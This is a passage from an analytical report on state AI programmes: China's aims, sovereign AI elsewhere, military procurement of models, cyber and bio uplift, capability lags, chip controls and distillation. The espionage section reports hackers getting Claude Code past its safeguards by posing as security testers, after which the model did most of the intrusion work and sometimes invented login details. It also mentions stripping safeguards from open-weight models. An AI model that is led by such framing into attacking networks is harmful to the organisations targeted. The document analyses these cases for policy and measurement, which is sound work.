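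The two aims are also compatible. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that China can grow richer by integrating AI into its economy while also pursuing AGI. A government that wants useful agents in every office needs capable general models, and sales of those agents help pay for better ones. The state invested in DeepSeek after Liang told investors that he put AGI ahead of short-term profit. That investment is better evidence of support for frontier work than most official slogans, though officials may have valued DeepSeek mainly as a customer for Chinese chips.

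The evidence suggests that China funds several routes to AGI but puts most of its effort into adoption and self-sufficiency. It does not point to a centrally directed rush to AGI like the one Aschenbrenner predicts for the United States.

How Beijing allocates its scarcest chips would be better evidence of its aims than another policy document. The CSET view would look much stronger if Beijing reserved the best chips for one or two laboratories, or ordered Alibaba and DeepSeek to pool theirs for a single training run. It would also look much stronger if the state fund used its votes to stop DeepSeek releasing its weights, or if a budget appeared for building a general system by a deadline. The opposing view would gain support if, for several more years, officials judged success by adoption and left the chips spread across competing companies. A secret programme could mislead both sides, but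 it would still have to get chips and researchers from somewhere.

### Sovereign AI in other countries

The US order that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave other governments a good reason to want AI of their own. Politicians often call this "sovereign AI", though the term covers anything from building a local data centre to training a national model.

The Gulf states have money and cheap energy, so they finance computing power. The United Arab Emirates has invested in American developers and is building a large data-centre campus with American partners in Abu Dhabi. It accepted export controls and limits on its work with China in return for access to advanced US computing power, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026). Saudi Arabia is taking a similar approach through Humain, which its sovereign wealth fund owns. Both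 countries can host models that they don't control. The UAE has also trained its own open-weight Falcon models, but the US government could restrict the chips the UAE needs for a much larger successor.

Japan, South Korea, India and France put more emphasis on national models. Japan's GENIAC programme subsidises computing power for domestic developers. In 2025 South Korea selected five teams to compete for government chips and money, aiming to produce one or two national models. India gave the start-up Sarvam subsidised computing power to train a model for Indian languages. France's state investment bank holds shares in Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models, much as Canada is taking a stake in Cohere.

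These programmes can produce models that work well in local languages or that a ministry can run on its own machines, but they are too small to keep up with the frontier. In October 2025 the United States had about 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, China 231,000 and the other six G7 countries together 79,000, according to the Epoch AI data that Abecassis and colleagues use. Epoch's list of clusters is incomplete, so the proportions matter more than the totals. Still, no likely correction would close a gap that large.

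Russia has the motive to build its own models but can't legally buy the chips. Sberbank, which is majority state-owned, develops GigaChat, and the internet company Yandex has its own model. Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, sanctions have stopped Nvidia from selling to Russia and Taiwan's factories from making advanced chips for it. Smuggling can supply a modest cluster but probably not several hundred thousand chips, and downloading a Chinese open-weight model is much easier.

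The Tony Blair Institute advises most governments to give up on self-sufficiency and instead secure access to foreign frontier models, use AI widely, and keep enough domestic computing power for essential services. This is sensible for a health ministry, but it leaves a country exposed if its supplier's government decides to withhold the best models. The June order showed how quickly that can happen.

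### Pooling resources

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, whose 29 contributors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, argues that middle-sized economies could train a frontier model together even though none can do so alone. Training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty, so each partner could pay a fraction of the cost and share the model.

The Blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. It concludes that no middle-sized country could keep up alone without moving to something like a wartime economy. That seems exaggerated for a single cluster. In a $3 trillion economy, roughly the size of France's, $20.6 billion is about 0.7 per cent of GDP, a little below NASA's share at the peak of Apollo. Keeping up for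 years would be much harder, because the country would also have to pay for staff, experiments and operating costs, and soon buy a more expensive cluster.

The case for feasibility rests largely on Europe's planned "gigafactories", five data centres that would each have at least 100,000 specialised chips by 2027. Together they would have several times the capacity that the six non-US members of the G7 had in 2025. The partners would also share the cost of labelling data and look for better methods instead of trying to match American spending. The Blueprint cites DeepSeek and Mistral as developers that came fairly close to the frontier for less money.

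Its argument about researchers is less convincing. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. A partnership could approach these researchers, but the figure doesn't show how many would join. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still there in 2025. Higher pay and more computing power keep people at US institutions, and a new partnership would struggle to match either.

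The partners would also have to agree on where to put the chips, who may use the weights and what happens if one government objects to another's military use. CERN, the European physics laboratory that the Blueprint takes as a precedent, publishes its results and does not develop weapons. Airbus, its other precedent, is closer, since several governments built a successful manufacturer despite disagreeing about jobs and factories. But Airbus took decades to catch Boeing, and a frontier AI partnership would have to make decisions much faster. The Blueprint also acknowledges that its members would probably need to invest significantly more than they have planned.

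### What defence money changes

Military budgets might provide some of that investment. In the Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Bego (2026) argues that rising defence spending could help smaller countries build stronger AI industries. Silicon Valley grew partly out of Cold War military contracts. A defence ministry can be a reliable customer for a young company, and it may choose a domestic supplier even when a foreign product is better. Private investment in defence companies passed $48 billion in 2025.

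Much of that money, however, went to drones and other autonomous systems rather than general models. The big American technology companies spent more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in the same year. Defence money is therefore more likely to produce good specialised systems in Ukraine, Israel or South Korea than another OpenAI. Bego thinks smaller countries have a better chance in the races to spread AI and find uses for it than in the race to build the most advanced AI.

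She also considers what would happen if investors lost confidence in AI. Companies might turn to cheaper, open models, which would help countries that can't afford frontier AI. Governments might also keep their leading developers in business for strategic reasons. In that case, a financial crash could lead to more state ownership than any plan for a national project has.

The more an AI developer works for one country's military, the less other governments will trust its products and the more they will want their own. Bego expects this to divide the market into rival blocs with incompatible systems. Some blocs may pay more for weaker models, but a foreign government will not be able to take those models away.

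### Who could do it alone

Only the United States and China can plausibly train a frontier model today without help from another country. Either government would need the chips and staff of private companies. China would find it harder because it has less computing power and its domestic chips are not as good. But it has several experienced teams, and its government can combine them.

The United Arab Emirates could pay for a frontier model and might soon have enough chips on its territory to train one. It would still need a much larger research team and American permission to use the chips for that training. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea could each train a respectable general model some way behind the leaders. Reaching the frontier once would take a commitment the size of the Apollo program and chips from foreign suppliers, and staying there would mean repeating the effort as costs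 rose. Russia is further away because of sanctions, and India because it has put comparatively little money into training.

A government that only wants a capable model under its own control can avoid all of this by adapting an open-weight one.

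## What armed forces and intelligence services seek, and how much AI adds

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), appear to be taking this cheaper route. PLA officials have issued procurement notices for systems that can run models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other private developers on military networks. Such notices are some of the best public evidence of what a state wants from AI, because a buyer has to describe a product clearly enough for a company to supply it. They are much weaker evidence of what the buyer received.

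### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China also reviewed Chinese military purchasing records for their joint report on Chinese models. The table lists the notices that IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes.

| Date | What the military wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for an office network, which staff could adapt locally | Zhipu's GLM |
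| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen |
| May 2026 | Comments on a project to develop software and AI agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models |
| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | A model for a cyber range, where staff practise on computer systems | DeepSeek |

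The last notice matters most because it required the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". At least one part of the military therefore planned to train people to break into networks with help from a commercial model. The notice doesn't show that anyone delivered the system or that it worked. It also doesn't show that the company DeepSeek took part, since anyone can download its open models. The committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

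The committees found a closer connection at Zhipu. People associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees believe this bureau handles signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They concluded with "moderate confidence" that the bureau has a line of communication with Zhipu, but did not say what was discussed.

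For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, many of them meant for companies that had never worked with the military. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. The collection leaves out classified purchases, and the original documents are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check them. Because the study doesn't count requests by type, it shows the range of the military's interests better than their relative importance.

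### The capabilities states want

US intelligence agencies see similar interests in several countries. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which mainly covers the coming year, puts AI first among its technological challenges. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, said in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026) that the agencies expect AI to make both attackers and defenders faster and more effective in cyber operations. She gave the example of an extortion campaign in August 2025 that used an AI tool against governments, health services and religious institutions. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) calls the campaign China-run, but Gabbard's statement names no country, so the campaign is poor evidence of what a state is doing. She gave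 better evidence of motive in the case of North Korea, whose hackers probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, which helped pay for its weapons programmes.

Spies also need help with *intelligence analysis*, because they collect far more than they can read. Leaked files from ZRON, a Chinese hack-for-hire company, describe a dashboard that combines, sorts and analyses data for its customers, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation relayed in Minval Politika's *WSJ*. The company sells this tool as well as the stolen material itself. The data appears to include stolen diplomatic correspondence, and sales staff sometimes mention police units by name.

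Some analysts have used American models for the same purpose. Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, summarises a case that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 (HRIC, 2026). Operators whom Anthropic suspected of working for the Chinese government used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese church leaders, Tibetan organisations and Falun Gong practitioners. They also gathered floor plans and photographs of religious buildings. They presumably found Claude better or more convenient, since they used it even though capable Chinese models were available and Anthropic could monitor their activity.

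Interest in this kind of work predates today's chatbots. *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute*, in The Straits Times, reports that four founders of Zhipu worked on a project between 2018 and 2021 to analyse social media and map people's connections, including a knowledge base of "China-related key persons". One funder was an institute that MI5, Britain's security service, links to China's main spy agency, though the founders may not have known about the link. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, thinks the PLA has very likely built intelligence tools from both foreign and Chinese models. It also thinks the PLA is likely prioritising models trained further for intelligence tasks, because general models have proved limited.

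Commanders want faster decisions. Gabbard told senators that armed forces had already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decision-making. Probasco and colleagues explain that the PLA also hopes such tools will make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers. Its requests include systems that forecast unrest and political tension from news and social media, and a tool that automatically matches intelligence from several sources to a target's location. Forecasting systems could be dangerous in a crisis if they misread a rival's signals, and the rival could not know how they interpret its moves.

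For *autonomous weapons*, one Chinese request describes a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Public evidence on such weapons is incomplete, partly because Probasco and her co-authors left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later work. The Pentagon refused to accept Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare, which shows that the US military at least wants to keep the option open. Many of these weapons can use small, specialised models, so demand for them does not necessarily mean demand for frontier AI.

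For *influence operations*, the PLA's requests include technology for making and detecting deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images of real people). According to the 2025 US threat assessment, as reported in Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US*, the PLA probably planned to use language models to write fake news and imitate personas. The next year's assessment barely mentioned the subject. Defense One points out that the Trump administration had meanwhile dismantled efforts to counter misinformation, so the change doesn't show that foreign services have lost interest. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) draws instead on threat reports from technology companies and independent monitors.

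The evidence on *weapons science* is thinner. Gabbard said AI could help design weapons, but she gave no example. She also warned that chemical and biological warfare capabilities are advancing, without attributing this to AI. The clearest public case is Chandler, which the three American nuclear weapons laboratories built to answer questions about their own work. It shows that weapons scientists want such a tool, but not that the tool has improved a weapon.

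A state might also want *automated AI research*, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. A draft amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June lists this ability, alongside nuclear weapons and advanced hacking, among those that intelligence assessments should describe. This shows that some US legislators worry about automated AI research, but it isn't evidence that any armed force is pursuing it. The PLA's May notice about software and agents is closer to such evidence, though writing military software falls far short of designing a better frontier model.

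### What uplift means for experts

AI can give a novice a new ability, but military cyber units already have people who can break into networks. AI mostly helps these units finish sooner and attack more targets with the same staff, though the best models may also find weaknesses that the staff would have missed.

The invented numbers in the next table show how different the two cases can be. The novice makes one attempt a year. The unit has 20 specialists who each work 1,600 hours a year, and one operation takes 200 hours of their time. AI takes over 80 per cent of that work, and the staff then need only a tenth as long for that part, to check and correct it. The remaining 20 per cent takes as long as before. The unit's speed therefore rises by a factor of

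$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s} = \frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/10} \approx 3.6$$

where $p$ is the share of the work that AI takes over and $s$ is how much faster that share goes. Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law.

| | Novice | Staffed cyber unit |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year, without and with AI | 1 and 1 | 160 and 571 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds, without and with AI | 0.1% and 2% | 30% and 30% |
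| Expected successes a year, without and with AI | 0.001 and 0.02 | 48 and 171 |
| Improvement as a ratio | 20 times | 3.6 times |
| Extra successes a year | About 0.02 | About 123 |

AI helps the novice by a far larger factor than it helps the unit, but the novice will still almost certainly fail. The unit's modest relative gain lets it break into 123 more networks. An evaluator who reports only ratios would therefore wrongly rank the novice as the greater danger.

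By the same formula, if the staff still have to do 20 per cent of the work themselves, the unit can never work more than five times as fast, however good the model is. The gain would also shrink if hasty, automated attacks alerted more defenders. If the success rate dropped from 30 to 10 per cent, the unit would have 57 successes a year, hardly more than the 48 it had without AI. How much a cyber unit gains therefore depends on which tasks AI can take over and whether the work stays careful.

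### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case of a state group using a frontier model is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

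Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. At its busiest, the system made thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human team could match. But only a small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

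If the hackers did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, Amdahl's law would limit their speedup to five to ten times. Anthropic's figure doesn't establish that they did, because it describes who carried out the steps, not how long experts would have needed without Claude or how much time the hackers spent correcting it. There was also no comparison group of similar hackers working without AI. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account, and the company has an interest in showing both that its model is powerful and that its monitoring works.

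The case shows that a state group found the tool useful enough to risk discovery. Anthropic could catch the hackers and close their accounts only because they used its service rather than their own copy of a model.

### Tests on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute measures what models can do without human help. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to taking control. The Institute estimates that a human expert would need well over ten hours to finish it.

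The Institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It gave each a budget of 10 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest, completed 1.7 of the 32 steps on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. A budget ten times as large improved results by up to 59 per cent, and the best single run reached step 22. In April 2026 the Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release. It completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

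A success rate of three in ten is useful to a state that can try repeatedly. If attempts are independent, five of them give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$), and a service with plenty of chips can make many more. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a failed one may alert the defenders. The simulated network had no active defenders and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms, so the scores probably overstate how well a model would do alone against a well-protected target.

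The test results may also understate what a cyber unit could do, because its specialists can help whenever the model gets stuck. A model that stalls at step 22 fails the test, but it might have saved an expert most of a day. The Institute has measured how far AI can get by itself, which is related to, but not the same as, uplift for experts.

States no longer need an American company's permission to use models of roughly this kind. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) by itself, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also identified the model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The committee says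 removing the model's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

The committee also cites a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions within a few days in the autumn of 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. The choice of tool shows that people are using freely available models against well-funded targets, but it doesn't identify the attacker.

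The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued its own warning in June 2026. Its members see far more attacks than any AI company does, so their concern deserves weight. But outsiders can't learn from a warning how much faster or more successful AI makes a state's hackers, and the agencies have an interest in larger cyber budgets.

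### What a trial with novices says about weapons programmes

An experiment in biology was better designed but addressed a different question. Between June and August 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt five general laboratory tasks with either leading AI models of the time or the internet alone. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks.

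Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6 per cent of the internet group (about five) managed it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, but this also fell short of the usual threshold for significance. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

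These results are a useful correction to tests in which novices only answer questions, such as the trial Zhang describes. Knowing the answer evidently doesn't give someone manual skill, at least within a few weeks.

The trial is weak evidence about a state weapons programme, because almost every condition is different. A state doesn't need AI to teach these techniques, because it can hire people who have practised them for decades. Experts can also recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, and they have proper equipment, colleagues and years to try again. AI might help them choose between designs, interpret results or plan fewer experiments, but the trial measured none of this. The models it used are also old. The novices' results don't show whether a trial with experts and 2026 models would find a large benefit or none at all.

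### How long armed forces take to use new models

Some analysts think the quality of the models matters less than how quickly armed forces can put them to use. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* gives the advantage to the military that does this fastest. Armed forces usually need years to buy, test and approve a new system and train people to use it, while a frontier model is out of date within months. If a rival's military takes three years to absorb a new model, that model poses little immediate danger, and today's test results overstate what states can do.

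Some evidence supports this. The official who complained about GenAI.mil could do the same work much faster on his own Claude subscription. China's large defence companies have struggled to develop the technologies the PLA wants, so the PLA has turned to commercial suppliers. In October 2024 the PLA wanted a language model for an office network, and in July 2026 it was still looking for one to use in cyber training.

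Cyber units can adopt AI much faster than an army can buy drones. They already work on computers, and a model needs no factory, runway or new ammunition. A small team can try it on one operation and abandon it if it fails. Anthropic first released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025, and by September a state-sponsored group had built an espionage campaign around it. The PLA's short deadlines also suggest that it has found ways round its slower procurement system. The Pentagon moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to new suppliers within roughly half a year.

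The delay therefore depends on the capability. Hackers, analysts and propagandists can start using a new model within months. Command systems take longer, because they need reliable data from many units and officers who trust the results. Autonomous weapons also need hardware that works in bad weather and under electronic attack. The objection is strong for command systems and autonomous weapons but weak for cyber operations, where the evidence of current capability is also best.

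### How to measure state uplift

The missing experiment is a randomised trial with experts. A government could ask teams of professional network security testers to attack a series of realistic, defended networks. Each team would be allowed to use AI on some of the networks, chosen at random, and not on the others. The models should have no safeguards, because a state's own copy might have none. Judges who didn't know which attempts had used AI would record how many hours of skilled work each success took, how often the defenders noticed, and how much of the stolen information was real.

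Such a trial would need about 160 attempts with AI and 160 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30 to 45 per cent. Measuring speed usually takes fewer attempts, because every completed attempt gives a time. Researchers would also have to repeat the trial as models improve, since a result from 2025 would be a poor guide to 2026.

Weapons science would need its own trial, with experienced scientists working on harmless problems that require similar reasoning and laboratory skill. The trial should measure how much time and how many experiments they need with and without AI, since most of them could eventually solve the problem without help. A government could publish the ratio between the two results and its margin of error while keeping the tasks secret.

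The NSA and its counterparts may already have some data on how much AI helps their own teams. If skilled staff achieved three or four times as much with AI against defended networks, that would be strong evidence that AI greatly improves state cyber operations. If they attempted far more attacks but hardly any more succeeded, the volume of AI-assisted activity would overstate the danger.

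## How fast a state behind the frontier can catch up

When a new model helps one state's hackers or scientists, a rival's get the same help only once the rival has an equally good model. The capability lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. Published estimates of China's average lag mostly fall between four and nine months, and they differ partly because they measure different things.

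### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date on which it would have matched the frontier. It compared the models on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, so they are a fair stand-in for China's progress.

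This test is generous to the follower. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch re-estimated them many times from random samples of the data and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, shows how much the method matters. It scored 151.6, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 and slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November, so it was eight months behind counting from GPT-5 or five counting from Gemini 3 Pro.

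Epoch compared Chinese and American models directly and found that the Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In Epoch's September 2026 analysis, the best score rose by about 14 points a year, so seven months corresponds to about eight points ($14 \times 7/12 \approx 8.2$), roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open models were also eight points behind closed ones in early 2026, which suggests that four months is a low estimate.

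The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026. The two institutions use different tests, so Epoch's higher figure doesn't show that the lag grew over the summer.

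Private tests tend to show longer lags. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it included unpublished tasks and found the model about eight months behind. The benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen suggested a lag of only two months, though CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek itself admitted to three to six. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time.

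Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, which may explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that testing can also overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the original.

The longest recent estimate of the gap, nine months, is partly a forecast. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could reach that length if American companies stopped distillation. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests, and quotes former White House AI adviser David Sacks's estimate of "six to nine months".

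| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general ability | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and US models, five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
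| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese and Western models, if new restrictions work | Up to 9 months |

All of these figures come from models that outsiders can test. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. For example, selected organisations were using Anthropic's Mythos Preview before the public could buy anything like it. A secret Chinese model would make the true gap smaller, though Beijing would have to hide the computing capacity needed to train it.

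The relevant gap for a threat model is between what two governments can use, which is slightly different again from the earlier measures. The NSA may see an American model a month before release, while a Pentagon office waits months for features that ordinary subscribers already have.

### Chips, rented and home-made

A state that wants to train its own frontier model needs chips, and the United States has required a licence to ship Nvidia's H100 to China since 2022. Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries, but a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this too. Overseas data centres now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with computing power equivalent to more than about 750 H100s, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Some operators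 already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and officials will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

The limit leaves room for useful work. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026, with $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If 750 H100s each performed $10^{15}$ operations a second and did useful work 40 per cent of the time, they would need

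$$\frac{5.8 \times 10^{24}}{750 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

or a little over seven months. A company could therefore repeat that run below the limit, but slowly, and its next flagship will probably need much more computing.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents most of its training capacity and prefers foreign providers. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the time between its major releases could double from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas access. They expect its next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is also late and may not appear until at least the first quarter of 2027. These are anonymous accounts of internal plans, and companies that want the rule relaxed have a reason to stress the damage.

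The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated how much a shortage of chips should matter. ChinaTalk summarises its reasoning. The leading US laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad, and past progress suggests that this advantage should be worth about 13 months. If each doubling of computing power buys the same amount of time, the expected lead in months is

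$$L = 13 \times \frac{\log R}{\log 16} - D$$

where $R$ is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power and $D$ is the time China recovers through distillation. IFP puts $D$ at about 6.5 months, which gives a lead of 6.5 months, close to the lag that Epoch observes. If Chinese laboratories lost half their computing power, $R$ would rise from 16 to 32 and the lead would grow by about three months. If they kept their chips but lost everything they gain from distillation, it would grow to 13. Anthropic claims that closing the chip loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, though it would profit from weaker Chinese competitors.

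The formula depends heavily on $R$, which nobody can measure precisely. Epoch's cluster data from October 2025 put the ratio between the two countries closer to five to one, although the data covered only known clusters and included some outside the leading laboratories. At that ratio, the formula gives a lead of about seven and a half months if there is no distillation. IFP may therefore be right about the total lag but wrong about how much of China's progress comes from copying.

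China's other option is to make its own chips. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200. At low precision, the Huawei chip performs 2 quadrillion operations a second, against 35 to 50 quadrillion for the Nvidia chip. Matching one Rubin would take roughly 18 to 25 Huawei chips for computing speed and about five for memory speed. Connecting so many chips for a long training run is a hard engineering problem, even with plenty of electricity.

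DeepSeek and Zhipu are working with Huawei to train models on Chinese hardware. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether that hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the level of leading Western developers. Until then, Chinese developers can combine domestic chips with the Nvidia chips they already have.

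### Learning from the leader's answers

Distillation needs far fewer chips. A developer sends questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to make the teacher's answers more likely. For a question $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, the training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

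where $p_\theta$ is the probability the student gives to the next token in the teacher's answer. The student gets feedback on every token. If it had tried the problem alone, it might have learned only whether its final answer was right. A worked solution also shows the student a method, which it can apply to similar problems.

Developers everywhere distil models, often with permission or from their own models. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) writes that his employer, the AI company Zyphra, also distils because paying people to write training examples is slower and far more expensive. He thinks the method is limited because distilled answers mostly prepare a model for later training, while the large gains come from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems that a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever worked. The student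 model has to do that practice itself, on its developer's own chips.

A teacher model's answers also don't contain its training data, the code used to train it or the lessons of failed experiments. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects the refinements behind interim releases, while losing rented chips affects the big training runs behind flagship models. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a developer with little computing power can catch up by copying, but it can overtake its rivals only by finding better methods and data of its own faster than they do.

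American companies have made copying harder. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, but one of Reuters' sources blamed such safeguards for part of Zhipu's delay. Another said that Moonshot had started distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

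Hiding a model's reasoning protects its mathematical skill from being copied better than it protects its programming skill. A customer who uses Claude to write software still has to see the code and the steps Claude took, and another model can be trained on both. In ChinaTalk's view, programming is where Chinese developers have copied most and come closest to the Americans. This matters for states because programming skill is also useful for finding software flaws and for AI research.

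The Chinese armed forces also distil US models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports on a July 2026 Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of them collected by Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation. Researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit wanted a model to summarise military software, but they could not trust an outside company with classified code. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that runs entirely on military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for a system that classifies social media posts.

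Some of the cases in the review have little to do with American AI. For example, the PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to make an image-processing model small enough to fit on a drone. This is a standard engineering technique, so the review's total of 80 overstates how often the military copied a frontier model.

The cases also involve small tasks and old models, such as GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, explains that such papers usually appear one or two years after the work, so they set a minimum for what the PLA can do now. He calls the role of distilling Western models in Chinese AI "not decisive". Three of his references seem to have been swapped, but Reuters says it verified the literature itself. The review is good evidence that military researchers want private models with some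 of the abilities of American ones, but weak evidence that distillation has given the PLA anything close to a frontier system.

A follower that learns this way also depends on the leader to keep releasing models. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of fresh material to learn from. The gap between the two countries' public models might then change very little.

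### Downloading an open model

Most countries only have to wait until somebody releases an open-weight model as good as the one they want. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, Russia, Iran or Brazil can download them the same day, and export controls don't prevent this.

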